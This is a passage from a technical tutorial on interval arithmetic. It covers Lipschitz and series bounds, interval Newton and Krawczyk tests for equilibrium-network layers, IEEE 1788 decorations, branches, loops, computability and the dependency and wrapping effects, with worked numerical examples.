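A *Lipschitz constant* L for f on an interval is a limit on how fast f can change there: for any two points, the values of f differ by at most L times the distance between the points. If the interval has midpoint m and radius r, no point is further than r from m, so

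F(X) = [f(m) − L · r, f(m) + L · r]

is sound. For a differentiable function, L can be any number at least as large as the absolute value of the derivative throughout the interval. With several inputs, we add up one such term for each input.

The derivation of g above also gives a Lipschitz constant for GELU. The slope is steepest at √2, where it is about 1.1289. On [−2, 0], this gives −0.1587 ± 1.1289, or about [−1.288, 0.971], which is even wider than the bound from rewriting. Lipschitz bounds are tighter on narrow intervals, particularly if we compute a separate constant for each one. On [−0.8, −0.7], the slope stays between about −0.020 and 0.024, so we can use L = 0.024.

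| Method on [−0.8, −0.7] | Result |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound with L = 1.13 | about [−0.227, −0.113] |
| Rewriting as x · Φ(x) | about [−0.194, −0.148] |
| Lipschitz bound with L = 0.024 | about [−0.172, −0.168] |
| Exact range | about [−0.1700, −0.1693] |

Each of these intervals contains the range, so a program can compute several and return their intersection. The mean value form tightens the Lipschitz bound by using the whole interval of slopes instead of only the largest absolute value.

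The Lipschitz constant has to be a proved upper bound. *CertViT* (2023), a paper on certifying image classifiers, takes GELU's constant from a graph as 1.12, which is slightly too low. On an interval of radius 0.1 centred on √2, the upper bound computed with 1.12 is about 0.0008 below GELU's maximum. The error is small, but the resulting certificate no longer proves anything. Rounding up to 1.13 would have kept the bound valid and loosened it only slightly.

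### Series and polynomials with a proved remainder

So far we have assumed a rule for Φ, which has no formula in terms of finitely many arithmetic operations, exponentials and roots. The same goes for the error function erf, which is Φ after shifting and rescaling. For such functions, we can compute a polynomial p instead and prove a bound ε on the error:

|f(x) − p(x)| ≤ ε for every x in the stated range.

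Suppose p approximates f to within ε on X = [l, u]. If P is an interval extension of p, then P(X) + [−ε, ε] contains the range of f on X. If f is increasing, [p(l) − ε, p(u) + ε] also contains this range, even if p is not monotone.

Borisevich (2026), in *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks*, does this for GELU. The starting point is

Φ(y) = 1/2 + (1/√(2π)) · (y − y³/6 + y⁵/40 − y⁷/336 + y⁹/3456 − …).

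The terms alternate in sign, so once they shrink steadily, the true sum lies between any two consecutive partial sums, and the error is at most the first omitted term. For y = 1, the partial sum of the bracket is 0.855647 after five terms and 0.855622 after six. Multiplying by 1/√(2π) and adding 1/2 puts Φ(1) in [0.84134, 0.84136]. Since Φ is increasing and Φ(0) = 1/2, its values on [0, 1] lie in [0.5, 0.84136].

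For large |y| the early terms grow before they shrink. Counting terms from k = 0, they shrink once 2(k + 1) ≥ y², which is enough for the error bound, and at least halve once k + 1 ≥ y². Borisevich writes that they halve once 2(k + 1) ≥ y², which is too strong. For y = 4 and k = 7, which meet that condition, the next term is still 88% as large as the last.

Far from zero, it is easier to bound GELU(y) without the series. Borisevich uses a bound on the normal tail to show that GELU(y) is within e^(−y²/2)/2 of 0 for large negative y, and within the same distance of y for large positive y. For example, GELU(−6) lies between −0.000000008 and 0.

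Standard functions rarely require deriving bounds from scratch, because Rump developed algorithms with rigorous and very sharp bounds for all the elementary ones. For any other function, the bound on the remainder needs a proof that covers the whole range of inputs.

### Values defined by an equation

Some operations have no formula to evaluate at all. A *deep equilibrium network*, also known as an implicit network, has a layer that returns a solution z of an equation such as

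z = tanh(Az + Bx + b),

where x is the input and the weights A, B and b are fixed. It behaves like a network that applies the same layer forever. An interval rule has to bound z for every x in a box.

Take one neuron, z = tanh(0.5z + x), with x in X = [0.2, 0.4]. We are looking for zeros of

g(x, z) = z − tanh(0.5z + x).

The *interval Newton test* starts from a guess Z for where the solutions lie. Let m be the midpoint of Z, and let g′ now be the derivative of g with respect to z. Compute

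N = m − g(X, m) / g′(X, Z)

in interval arithmetic. This division requires that the interval for g′ exclude zero.

Every solution in Z lies in N. If z* in Z solves the equation for some x in X, then by the mean value theorem, g(x, m) = g′(x, ξ) · (m − z*) for some ξ between m and z*. Solving for z* gives m − g(x, m)/g′(x, ξ), which lies in N.

If N lies inside Z, there is also exactly one solution in Z for each x. There can't be two, because g′ doesn't change sign. Suppose there were none, with g increasing and positive on all of Z, and let a be the lower end of Z. The mean value theorem, applied between a and m, gives a slope g′(x, ξ) for which m − g(x, m)/g′(x, ξ) is below a. That value belongs to N, so N would not lie inside Z. The other cases work the same way.

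For the neuron, try Z = [0.3, 0.7], so m = 0.5.

1. g(X, m) = 0.5 − tanh([0.45, 0.65]), about [−0.072, 0.078].
2. 0.5Z + X = [0.35, 0.75], which puts the slope g′ in about [0.556, 0.702].
3. N is about [0.359, 0.630].

This is inside the guess [0.3, 0.7], so for every x in [0.2, 0.4] the guess contains exactly one solution, and it lies in [0.359, 0.630]. The exact range is about [0.365, 0.606].

If the interval for g′ contains zero, the test gives no information. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026), which uses interval Newton steps to find thresholds in a neural network, discards the step in that case.

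### The Krawczyk test

Krawczyk's version from 1969 avoids dividing by an interval. Choose an ordinary number C close to 1/g′ and compute

K = m − C · g(X, m) + (1 − C · g′(X, Z)) · (Z − m).

The interval K contains z − C · g(x, z) for every x in X and z in Z. If K is inside Z, then for each x in X the map from z to z − C · g(x, z) sends Z into itself, so it has a fixed point. That point is a zero of g if C isn't zero. With C = 1.6, the neuron's K is about [0.350, 0.640], slightly wider than N.

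*Symmetric Central Configurations in the Concave 4-Body Problem* (2025) states that Z contains exactly one solution if K lies strictly inside Z, and none if K and Z don't overlap. The inclusion must be strict because C = 0 gives K = Z for any equation, even one with no solution in Z.

With several unknowns, C becomes a matrix, usually an approximate inverse of the matrix of derivatives. *Gaussian Belief Propagation and Periodic Jacobi Matrices on Trees* (2026) notes that any matrix is allowed. A poor choice can make the test fail, but anything the test proves is still true. *Sensitivity Analysis Using a Fixed Point Interval Iteration* (Goldsztejn, 2008) shows that one successful test covers a whole box of inputs, because its intervals contain the quantities that a separate test for each input would use.

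The test is fast enough for large problems. *Certifying zeros of polynomial systems using interval arithmetic* (Breiding, Rose and Timme, 2020) used it to certify 3,264 solutions of a geometry problem in under three seconds, where earlier software had needed more than 36 hours. The paper also certified 92,752 solutions of a system from mechanical engineering. The published count had been 92,736.

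Choosing Z is harder, since a box that is too small or too large makes the test fail. Breiding and colleagues refine an approximate solution with ordinary Newton steps, estimate its remaining error, and take a box thousands of times wider than that estimate. Goldsztejn starts from an approximate solution and widens the box at each step until the test succeeds. Both methods are heuristics, but a bad guess only wastes time. Breiding and colleagues stress that a failed test doesn't mean there is no solution.

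An interval rule must still return bounds when the test fails. For the neuron, [−1, 1] is always valid because every solution is an output of tanh.

### Which solution does the layer return?

The tests can prove that Z contains exactly one solution, but there may be others outside Z. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) notes that equilibrium networks are not guaranteed in general to have a solution, or to have only one. For example, z = tanh(2z) has three solutions, 0 and about ±0.958. A certified box around 0.958 does not bound the layer's output if its solver converges to −0.958. So we also have to prove that the solution in the box is the one the program returns.

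The neuron above has only one solution because g′ is at least 0.5 everywhere, so g can cross zero only once. Jafarpour and colleagues give a similar condition for a whole layer. The layer has exactly one solution for each input if the activation's slope stays between 0 and 1 and, for every neuron, the weight on itself plus the sum of the absolute values of its weights from the other neurons is below 1.

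Under that condition, they also obtain bounds without guessing a box. They build a second equilibrium network with two values for each neuron, a lower and an upper bound, and solve it. For the single neuron, the two equations are

l = tanh(0.5l + 0.2) and u = tanh(0.5u + 0.4),

with solutions of about 0.365 and 0.606, which is the exact range. In larger layers, a negative weight from another neuron uses that neuron's opposite bound, and the result can be wider than the range. Wei and Kolter (2022), in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Interval Bound Propagation*, also solve for the bounds directly. They restrict the layer's weights so that the interval equation always has a unique solution, and report certified robustness comparable to that of ordinary networks of similar size.

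In both approaches, an iterative solver only approximates l and u. The program must therefore bound the remaining error, for instance with a Krawczyk test, and widen the interval to cover it.

### Testing a rule

Random tests are still worth running because one confirmed failure refutes the rule. Each test samples an interval X and points x inside it, then checks that f(x) lies in F(X). Passing these tests doesn't prove the rule, however many are run.

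The endpoint rule for GELU, like the one for the square, fails only on intervals with the turning point in their interior, so tests that use only positive inputs will never reveal the mistake.

Using −0.17 as the minimum of the tanh version is a subtler fault, because the function is below −0.17 only on an interval about 0.027 wide. A test that samples 1,000 points uniformly at random from [−10, 10] has about a one in four chance of missing it. If the test allows an error of 0.0001, as numerical tests often do, it will miss the fault every time.

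Comparing two programs has the same limits. Agreement is good evidence, but both programs could contain the same mistake. Althoff and Grebenyuk tested their rules against INTLAB, an established interval package, and left the twelve sine cases to visual inspection. An assumption can also be false even when no counterexample is known. Keiper assumed that a computer's standard functions are accurate to one unit in the last digit, and called this assumption "known to be false", although no violation was known in high-precision arithmetic.

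Tests are better at measuring tightness. A sound interval must contain every sampled value, so a computed interval only slightly wider than the sampled range can't be tightened much.

### A checklist for a new rule

1. Write down the exact function that the program computes, including any approximation it uses.
2. Try rewriting it in known operations first. Keep that rule as a fallback even if you find a sharper one.
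3. Prove the direction in each argument for every box on which the rule relies on it.
4. Prove that the list of turning points is complete. If you can't tell whether one lies in the interval, include it.
5. Round constants in the safe direction: minima down, maxima and Lipschitz constants up.
6. For a series or polynomial, prove an error bound that holds over the whole input range.
7. For an equation, prove that the box contains the solution the program returns, and decide what the rule returns if the test fails.
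8. Test intervals around every turning point and every boundary between cases, as well as single points and very wide intervals. Investigate every violation, however small.

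## Undefined points, jumps, branches and loops

Most of the rules so far apply to continuous operations that are defined at every input. Programs also take square roots of numbers that might be negative, round to a grid, choose between branches and repeat a step until a condition holds. All of these have interval extensions, but a sound interval for them can prove less than it seems to, and it may stay wide however narrow the input becomes.

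### Inputs with no value

Suppose an interval computation has to take the square root of [−1, 4]. Negative numbers have no real square root, so the rule can stop with an error, return the whole real line, or drop the negative inputs and bound the square roots of the rest. The same three options apply to division by an interval that contains zero.

| Policy | √[−1, 4] | [1, 2] / [−1, 1] | [1, 2] / [0, 4] |
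|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an error | no result | no result | no result |
| Return the whole line | (−∞, ∞) | (−∞, ∞) | (−∞, ∞) |
| Drop undefined points | [0, 2] | (−∞, ∞) | [0.25, ∞) |

Existing packages handled such inputs in different ways, and Pryce's *The Forthcoming IEEE Standard 1788 for Interval Arithmetic* lists this as one reason for writing a standard.

The last row requires a broader definition of interval that includes half-lines, the whole line and the empty set. *Formal introduction to interval arithmetic*, the documentation of inari, an interval library for the Rust programming language, gives the division rule for every combination of signs. When [1, 2] is divided by an interval with zero in its interior, the quotients are unbounded both above and below. If zero is an endpoint of the divisor, they are unbounded in only one direction.

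Raising an error is the cautious choice, but it often reports a problem that doesn't exist. For example, √(x · x) equals |x|, which is defined for every x. On [−1, 2] the multiplication rule returns [−2, 4], so a square root that rejects negative inputs would raise an error. Dropping the negative part before taking the root gives [0, 2], the exact range.

The definition of an interval extension lets a rule ignore points where the function is undefined, so van Emden and Moa argue that division by an interval containing zero need not be forbidden as a special case. Their rule for the square root is looser than necessary because it collects every y whose square lies in the input. For [−1, 4] it returns [−2, 2], which includes negative numbers that the square root function never produces.

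IEEE 1788 drops undefined points by default. In IEEE's draft of the simplified standard, √[−2, −1] is the empty set, and so is any interval divided by [0, 0]. An empty result proves that the function has no value anywhere on the box.

The fundamental theorem still holds, but only for inputs where the whole expression is defined. For √(1 + 1/x), these are the inputs with x ≤ −1 or x > 0, according to IEEE's 2013 draft. So a proof that a program's output stays below 0.5 may not cover the inputs on which the program fails.

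### Division inside an equation solver

Dropping undefined quotients can give wrong answers when the division comes from solving an equation. For example, the function g(x) = max(0, x)² is zero at every x from −1 to 0. When the interval Newton test is applied to g on Z = [−1, 0.2], the midpoint is m = −0.4, where g is 0, and the slope of g on Z lies in [0, 0.4]. Ordinary interval division drops 0/0, so it gives 0/[0, 0.4] = [0, 0]. The test then returns N = [−0.4, −0.4]. Because N lies inside Z, the test seems to prove that −0.4 is the only zero in Z.

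The test comes from the equation g(m) = slope · (m − z), where z is the unknown zero. If the slope and g(m) are both zero, every z satisfies it, so the correct result is the whole line. Pryce therefore replaces division in the test with *reverse multiplication*, which returns every s such that b · s = c for some b and c in the given intervals.

Reverse multiplication can also return two pieces. For c in [1, 2] and b in [−1, 1], the solutions of bx = c are x ≤ −1 and x ≥ 1. Their hull is the whole line, but a solver that keeps the pieces apart can discard the gap and search each piece separately.

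### Decorations

In IEEE 1788, each interval can carry a label, called a *decoration*, that records what the evaluation has established about the function on the whole input box.

| Decoration | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| com ("common") | defined and continuous on a bounded box, with bounded results |
| dac | defined and continuous on the box |
| def | defined on the box |
| trv ("trivial") | nothing |
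| ill | the interval is ill-formed, for example because its bounds are in the wrong order |

Each operation computes a decoration for its own step and returns the worst of that decoration and those of its inputs. This is valid because a composition of functions is defined if each function is defined on its inputs, and continuous if each is continuous on its inputs. The working group rejected a single global warning flag, like the ones used in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, because it works poorly on parallel computers.

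Pryce shows what can go wrong without decorations. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous function that maps a box into itself has a fixed point in the box, meaning a point where g(x) = x. An interval run can check the condition by computing g on the box and seeing whether the result stays inside. Take

g(x) = 2√x − 1/2,

whose fixed points are about 0.086 and 2.914.

On [2, 3] the run gives about [2.33, 2.96], which lies inside [2, 3]. The square root is defined and continuous on [2, 3], so the containment proves that a fixed point exists.

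On [−1, 1/16], dropping the negative inputs gives √[−1, 1/16] = [0, 1/4], and the final result is [−1/2, 0]. This also lies inside the input interval, but g has no fixed point there. The interval [−1/2, 0] is a sound bound on g. The error is applying Brouwer's theorem to a function that is undefined on most of the input interval. With decorations, the square root marks its result trv, and this label carries through to the final result, where it shows that the computation has proved nothing about a fixed point.

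A jump can produce the same kind of false proof. Let h(x) be 1 for x ≤ 0 and −1 for x > 0. On [−1, 1] its values have the hull [−1, 1], so h maps the box into itself. But h has no fixed point, because its only values are 1 and −1, and h(1) = −1 and h(−1) = 1. The correct decoration is def, which doesn't guarantee continuity. Brouwer's theorem requires continuity, so applying it takes a decoration of at least dac.

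The choice between com and dac can depend on how the function behaves at the edge of the box. The floor function, which rounds down to a whole number, jumps at 1 but is constant on [1, 1.5]. For this box, inari marks the result dac because dac only concerns the function within the box, while com would require continuity at 1 from both sides.

Decorations are conservative. For √(x · x) on [−1, 2], the square root's input is [−2, 4], so it returns trv, although the function equals |x|, which is defined and continuous everywhere. If the box is split at 0, x · x lies in [0, 1] on one piece and in [0, 4] on the other, so both pieces get com.

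JuliaIntervals' *Constructing intervals*, the manual page of a package for the Julia programming language, warns that intervals marked trv may not be trusted. This is good advice for anyone who wants to prove that a solution exists, but it is too strong for anyone who only needs a bound, since [0, 2] does contain every value of √x for x in [−1, 4].

Anyone who adds a partial operation therefore has to supply a decoration as well as an interval. IEEE's 2012 draft gives x + 1/x as an example. On [1/2, 2], evaluating the expression directly gives [1, 4], while a special rule can return the exact range [2, 2.5]. The rule should also return the decoration dac if the input excludes zero, and trv if it contains zero and other numbers.

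### When a comparison has no single answer

An if statement tests a condition such as x > 0. When x ranges over [−1, 1], the condition is true for some inputs and false for others. Many programming languages require a single truth value, and choosing either one can make the bounds unsound.

A contributor gives a simple example in GitHub's *Docs*, a discussion of branching in the same Julia package. The function f returns x + 3 if x > 0 and x − 3 otherwise. At the time, the package returned false for undecided comparisons, so on [−1, 1] it ran only the second branch and produced [−4, −2]. That interval omits every value from the first branch, including f(1) = 4.

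The sound procedure has three steps:

1. For each branch, find an interval containing the inputs that can reach it.
2. Run the branch on that interval.
3. Return the hull of the results.

The hull contains f(x) for every input x, because x takes one of the branches, that branch's interval contains f(x), and the hull contains that interval. In the example, the first branch maps [0, 1] to [3, 4] and the second maps [−1, 0] to [−4, −3], so the hull is [−4, 4].

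The first step is optional for soundness, since we could run every branch on the whole box, but it often tightens the result. For example, another function in the thread returns x − 1 if x > 1 and x otherwise. For x in [0.9, 1.1], running both branches on the whole interval gives [−0.1, 0.1] and [0.9, 1.1], whose hull is [−0.1, 1.1]. Restricting each branch's inputs first gives [0, 0.1] and [0.9, 1], whose hull is [0, 1], the tightest possible interval.

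Splitting the box into many pieces doesn't fix a wrong comparison. When one participant split [0.9, 1.1] into 1,000 pieces under the old policy, the combined result was about [0.0002, 1.0002]. The piece just above 1 still took the wrong branch, so the result doesn't contain f(1.0001) = 0.0001.

According to JuliaIntervals' *Philosophy*, the package now raises an error when a comparison is undecided. Even testing whether the interval [1, 2] equals itself raises an error, because two numbers drawn from it may differ. Boost, a collection of C++ libraries, also raises an error by default, but lets the programmer choose "certain" comparisons, which return false when undecided, or "possible" ones, which return true. Neither is safe in an ordinary if statement, because the program still runs only one branch. Boost can also return a third value, "indeterminate", which lets a program detect an undecided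 comparison and run both branches.

Merging branches also requires care with decorations. The 2012 draft allows an implementation to offer a hull operation that keeps the worse of the two branches' decorations. For the function h above, both branches are constants and therefore continuous, so the hull would carry the label com and revive the false fixed-point proof. Someone has to check that the branches meet. The draft gives an example in which they do:

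f(x) = √(x² − 4) if |x| > 2, and −√(4 − x²) otherwise.

On [1, 3], the formula for x up to 2 gives [−√3, 0] and the formula for x from 2 gives [0, √5], so the hull is about [−1.73, 2.24]. Both formulas equal 0 at x = 2, so f is continuous and the rule can pass on the input's decoration unchanged.

Taking the hull after each if statement limits the amount of computation, but it loses the information about which branch produced which value. Suppose a program sets a to 1 if x > 0 and to −1 otherwise, then sets b by the same test, and returns a · b. The answer is always 1. If we merge the branches after each test, a and b both get the interval [−1, 1], and so does their product. Following each path to the end gives exactly 1, but ten undecided tests can produce 1,024 paths.

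### Argmax, top-k and rounding

The simplest jump is a step function, such as

s(x) = 0 for x ≤ 1, and 1 for x > 1.

For a step function that equals 0 when x ≤ 1 and 1 when x > 1, the interval rule returns [0, 0] if the whole input interval lies at or below 1, [1, 1] if it lies entirely above 1, and [0, 1] otherwise. Several common operations are more complicated versions of this function.

The argmax operation returns the position of the largest number in a list, for example the label with the highest score. Suppose the scores of four labels lie in these intervals:

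| Label | Score | Can it come first? | Is it in the top two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [2.0, 2.7] | yes | undecided |
| 2 | [1.1, 1.9] | no | no |
| 3 | [2.6, 3.1] | yes | yes |
| 4 | [0.3, 2.5] | no | undecided |

A label can come first only if its upper bound is at least as large as every other label's lower bound. Here the largest lower bound is 2.6, so only labels 1 and 3 qualify. The answer as an interval is [1, 3], which includes label 2 even though it can't come first. The numbering of labels is arbitrary, so it is better to return the set {1, 3}.

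Top-k selection keeps the k largest entries. An entry is certainly selected if fewer than k others have upper bounds at or above its lower bound. It is certainly rejected if at least k others have lower bounds above its upper bound. With k = 2, these tests decide labels 3 and 2 but not 1 and 4.

The selected values are easier to bound than the selected positions. The second-largest score never falls when any score rises, so we can bound it by computing it once from all the lower bounds and once from all the upper bounds, which gives [2.0, 2.7]. The sum of the top two scores is also monotone and lies in [4.6, 5.8]. If we instead multiply each score by a selection variable (1 if selected, 0 if not, [0, 1] if undecided) and add the products, we get the wider interval [2.6, 8.3], because this calculation allows one to three selected labels when there are always two. When selection and summing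 occur together, it is therefore better to write one rule for both.

Rounding to a grid is monotone too, so rounding the endpoints gives the tightest bounds. On a grid with spacing 0.25, the interval [0.30, 0.36] shrinks to the single number 0.25. But [0.37, 0.38] straddles the midpoint 0.375, so it becomes [0.25, 0.5], which is 25 times as wide.

Rules based on slopes fail at jumps because a function with a jump has no Lipschitz constant on any interval around it. The derivative of rounding is zero wherever it exists, so one might carelessly use L = 0 in a Lipschitz bound. The midpoint of [0.30, 0.40] rounds to 0.25, so the bound on that interval would be [0.25, 0.25], which misses the value 0.5 at x = 0.40.

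### Loops

If a loop runs a fixed number of times, we can *unroll* it by copying its body once for each pass, which gives an ordinary graph without loops. Suppose x starts in [0, 1] and each pass replaces it with 0.5x + 1. After ten passes, the interval is about [1.9980, 1.9990], which is the exact range up to rounding.

Unrolling can also work when the number of passes through a loop depends on the data. Take a loop that halves x as long as x > 1, with x starting in [3, 5]. Two passes give [1.5, 2.5] and then [0.75, 1.25]. Values in [0.75, 1] leave the loop, and the rest go through one more pass and leave in [0.5, 0.625]. The hull of the two exit intervals is [0.5, 1].

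If there is no limit on the number of passes, unrolling may never finish. The alternative is to find an *invariant*, an interval I that contains every starting value and that the loop body maps into itself. By induction, x is in I after any number of passes. For example, if the body is 0.5x + 1 and x starts in [0, 2], then [0, 2] is an invariant because the body maps it to [1, 2]. An invariant bounds the final value of x if the loop stops, but does not prove that the loop stops.

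To search for an invariant, we can start with [0, 1], apply the body, take the hull of the old and new intervals, and repeat. This gives [0, 1.5], [0, 1.75], [0, 1.875] and so on. In exact arithmetic, the upper bound approaches 2 but never reaches it, so the search never ends.

*Widening*, part of Cousot and Cousot's theory of abstract interpretation, forces the search to end by overshooting. When a bound keeps moving, the analysis moves it out to the next value on a short list fixed in advance, such as 1, 10, 100 and infinity. Since the list is finite, each bound can move only finitely many times. Here the upper bound moves from 1 to 1.5, so widening sets it to 10. The loop body maps [0, 10] to [1, 6], which lies inside [0, 10], so [0, 10] is an invariant.

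We can then recover some precision. Every value after the first pass lies in [1, 6], and every starting value lies in [0, 1], so [0, 6] is also an invariant. Repeating this step gives [0, 4], [0, 3] and [0, 2.5], and we can stop at any point because every interval in the sequence is sound. If the list had contained only infinity, widening would have given [0, ∞), and the same steps would have left the upper bound infinite.

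The loop's condition can tighten the bounds that widening gives. If an integer i starts at 0 and increases by 1 while i < 100, widening may give the invariant [0, ∞). But only values from 0 to 99 enter the loop body, so the body produces values from 1 to 100. Adding the starting value 0 gives the tighter invariant [0, 100]. The loop ends only when i ≥ 100, so i is exactly 100 at the exit.

### Which functions allow bounds that shrink to a point?

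For the step function s, the bound around x = 1 stays at [0, 1] however narrow the input interval becomes. The function takes both values 0 and 1 on any interval that reaches both sides of 1, so no sound rule can give a bound of width less than 1.

A program can return sound intervals that shrink to f(x) whenever the input intervals shrink to x exactly when f is a *computable* real function. Logicians arrived at this notion of computability in several ways. In Ker-I Ko's version, a program that must find f(x) to within a given error can ask for x to any accuracy it chooses. Andrzej Grzegorczyk gave several definitions equivalent to Ko's. One requires that f map computable sequences to computable sequences, and that a program can compute how close two inputs must be for their values to agree to a given accuracy. In Klaus Weihrauch's framework, a machine reads an endless stream of increasingly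 accurate approximations to x and writes such a stream for f(x).

Moczurad and Zgliczyński's *Real-number Computability from the Perspective of Computer Assisted Proofs in Analysis* proves that, given arithmetic of unlimited precision, a function on a closed interval is computable in Ko's sense if and only if an interval program can bound its values as tightly as required. For any ε > 0, the program must cut the interval into finitely many pieces and return a sound output at most ε wide for each piece.

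In one direction, suppose we have the pieces, and let δ be the width of the narrowest. To approximate f(x), we approximate x to within δ, find a piece containing that approximation, and return any number from the piece's output. The true x lies in that piece or one next to it, so the result is within 3ε of f(x). In the other direction, if f is computable, then so is a limit on how fast it can change, and the program can use that limit to decide how finely to cut.

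A function that is computable in this sense must be continuous. For every ε > 0, there is an input interval I that extends to both sides of x and has an output at most ε wide. By soundness, this output contains both f(x) and f(y) for every y in I, so the two values differ by at most ε. Therefore, f is continuous at x. *Computability and Analysis, a Historical Approach* (Brattka, 2016) traces the observation that computable functions are continuous to Émile Borel in 1912, before anyone had a precise definition of an algorithm.

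Moczurad and Zgliczyński object that Weihrauch's framework calls a step function uncomputable, though any programmer can write one in a single line. They propose a weaker notion that allows single-point inputs. The program can then return [0, 0] for [1, 1], so s passes the test. But this works only if the computer can store the position of the jump exactly, and chaining two functions that pass can produce one that fails. The sine passes the weaker test, and so does a step at 0, but the step applied to the sine jumps at π, which has no exact finite representation in ordinary number formats. This is a serious drawback in a method built on chaining, so the strict definition seems more useful here.

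In *Interval Representations*, Santiago, Bedregal and Acióly (2004) prove that the tightest extension of a continuous function, which returns the exact range, is *Scott-continuous*. For a nested series of intervals, this means that the result on their intersection equals the intersection of their results. Truncation, which cuts off the digits after the decimal point, has jumps, and its tightest extension is not Scott-continuous. The extension returns [4, 5] for [4.9, 5], [4.99, 5] and every later interval in the series, but [5, 5] for their intersection, the point 5. It is still sound and inclusion isotonic, but its results do not converge to [5, 5] as the intervals shrink. Santiago and colleagues conclude that Scott continuity is too strict a condition, since computers can clearly truncate numbers, but they leave the search for a better one open.

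### The maximum and where it occurs

If f is computable on a closed box, so is its maximum there. For any ε > 0, we can cut the box into pieces whose output intervals are at most ε wide. If M is the largest of these intervals' upper bounds, then no value of f exceeds M, and every value on the piece that gives M is at least M − ε. So the maximum lies in [M − ε, M].

Finding a point where f reaches this maximum is harder. Grzegorczyk asked whether every computable function on [0, 1] attains its maximum at a computable point, meaning one that some program can approximate to any accuracy. As Brattka recounts, Daniel Lacombe showed in 1957 that some don't, and Ernst Specker proved this independently in 1959. Such a function still attains its maximum, because it is continuous, but only at points that aren't computable.

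With interval arithmetic, a program can discard any piece of the domain where the function's upper bound is below its lower bound on another piece, since no maximum can occur there. The remaining pieces contain all the maximising points, and their left edge moves towards the leftmost maximising point as the program cuts the domain more finely. But the program can't tell how far the edge still has to move, because it may discard a remaining piece at the next level of accuracy.

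*Cheap Non-standard Analysis and Computability* (2018) proves that a maximising point is always computable if it is isolated, meaning that no other maximising points are arbitrarily close to it. A function like Specker's must therefore have infinitely many maximising points, none of them isolated.

A more ordinary difficulty arises when a function has two peaks of nearly equal height. If the lower peak grows slightly taller than the other, the maximum value barely changes, but its position jumps to that peak. A program that had to return the position for every such function would be computing a step function. Likewise, for the scores above, the bounds on the highest score shrink as the input interval shrinks, but near a tie the bounds on the winning label do not.

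Every computable function that is negative at 0 and positive at 1 has a computable zero in between. But Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved in 1989 that there is a computable sequence of such functions for which no single program can compute a zero of every function. The difficulty comes from functions that rise to a plateau at a height near 0 and then rise again. The zero lies to the right of the plateau if its height is slightly below 0, and to the left if it is slightly above. The interval Newton test rules out such plateaus by requiring an interval of slopes that excludes 0.

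## Why interval bounds come out too wide and how to tighten them

Every sound bound must be wide near a jump. Expression evaluation also returns wide bounds for smooth functions, but much of that width is avoidable. The *excess width* of a computed interval is its width minus the width of the hull of the true range.

### The dependency problem

For x in [0, 1], the subtraction rule bounds x − x by

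[0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1],

although x − x is always 0. The rule receives two intervals and no information that both stand for the same number. It therefore bounds x − y for every pair x, y in [0, 1], and for that function [−1, 1] is the exact range.

The same thing happens less visibly in x · (1 − x) for x in [0.4, 0.6]. The function equals 0.24 at both ends and peaks at 0.25 in the middle, so its range is [0.24, 0.25]. In the interval run, 1 − x also lies in [0.4, 0.6], and the product is

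[0.4, 0.6] · [0.4, 0.6] = [0.16, 0.36].

This is 20 times as wide as the range. The lower bound of 0.16 would require x to be 0.4 in the first factor and 0.6 in the second.

Overestimation is worst in sums and differences whose terms nearly cancel. If x and y are both about 1,000 and always differ by about 1, then x − y is small, but its computed interval is as wide as the intervals for x and y combined.

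### Formulas that use each variable once

Evaluating an expression is exact when each variable occurs only once, as van Emden and Moa's theorem showed for set extensions. For intervals, this holds on every box where the evaluation is defined, if the operations are continuous and have exact rules. Alefeld and Mayer credit this interval result to Moore.

The proof is by induction, starting from the variables. Suppose the last operation combines two subformulas g and h, whose computed intervals are exact. Since g and h share no variables, every pair of numbers from the two intervals can occur, so an exact rule for the last operation returns exactly the values the whole formula can take.

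Continuity matters because it keeps the intermediate ranges free of gaps. The earlier step function s jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1. The expression (s(x) − 1/2)² uses x once and always equals 1/4. On [0, 2], though, the rule for s returns [0, 1], which includes values between 0 and 1 that s never takes, so the final result is [0, 1/4].

The theorem is a reason to look for a formula that repeats variables less often. For example, a/(a + b) equals 1/(1 + b/a) when a isn't zero. For positive a and b, the second formula gives the exact range without the earlier monotonicity argument. Completing the square gives the exact range of any quadratic in one variable, if squaring has its own rule.

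Some functions have no formula for which naive interval computation gives exact bounds. Kosheleva, Kreinovich and Sriboonchitta prove this for x³ − xy in *Simplest Polynomial for Which Naive (Straightforward) Interval Computations Cannot Be Exact*. If y is a fixed number between 1 and 3 and x runs over [0, 1], the minimum is at x = √(y/3) and equals −(2/3) · y · √(y/3). The rules for arithmetic, whole-number powers, minimum and maximum all compute their endpoints by choosing among ratios of polynomials, so chaining them gives only more ratios of polynomials and cannot produce this square root. A rule written for the whole expression x³ − xy could compute the square root and be exact.

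### The wrapping effect

Exact bounds on every single quantity aren't enough when a computation has several outputs. Take the square with x and y in [−1, 1] and rotate it by 45 degrees:

x′ = (x − y)/√2

y′ = (x + y)/√2

Each formula uses each variable once, so the interval for each output is exact, about [−1.414, 1.414]. But the actual set of outputs is a diamond with half the area of the box around it, so the box's four corners contain points that no input produces.

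The next rotation starts from this larger box. After eight rotations the square is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide as the square. Smaller steps widen the box even more over a full turn, by a factor of about 480 for one-degree steps. As the steps shrink, the factor approaches e^(2π), about 535.

This is the *wrapping effect*. Neumaier (2002) classes it in *Taylor forms* as a special form of dependence, because x′ and y′ depend on the same inputs. He also links it to the depth of the computation. Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by a matrix, much as a rotation does, so boxes also widen from layer to layer in a deep network.

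Merging consecutive linear steps into one removes the wrapping between them. For example, two rotations by 45 degrees combine into one rotation by 90 degrees, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x) and maps the square exactly to itself. The linear layers of a neural network can't be merged this way because there are nonlinear operations between them.

### The mean value form

When no better formula is available, a derivative can help. Let m be the midpoint of X and let F′ be an interval extension of the derivative of f. The *mean value form* is

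F(X) = f(m) + F′(X) · (X − m).

The mean value form is sound because, for every x in X, the mean value theorem gives some ξ between m and x with f(x) = f(m) + f′(ξ) · (x − m). With several inputs, the formula has one such product for each partial derivative.

The derivative of x(1 − x) is 1 − 2x, which lies in [−0.2, 0.2] for x in [0.4, 0.6]. So

F(X) = 0.25 + [−0.2, 0.2] · [−0.1, 0.1] = [0.23, 0.27].

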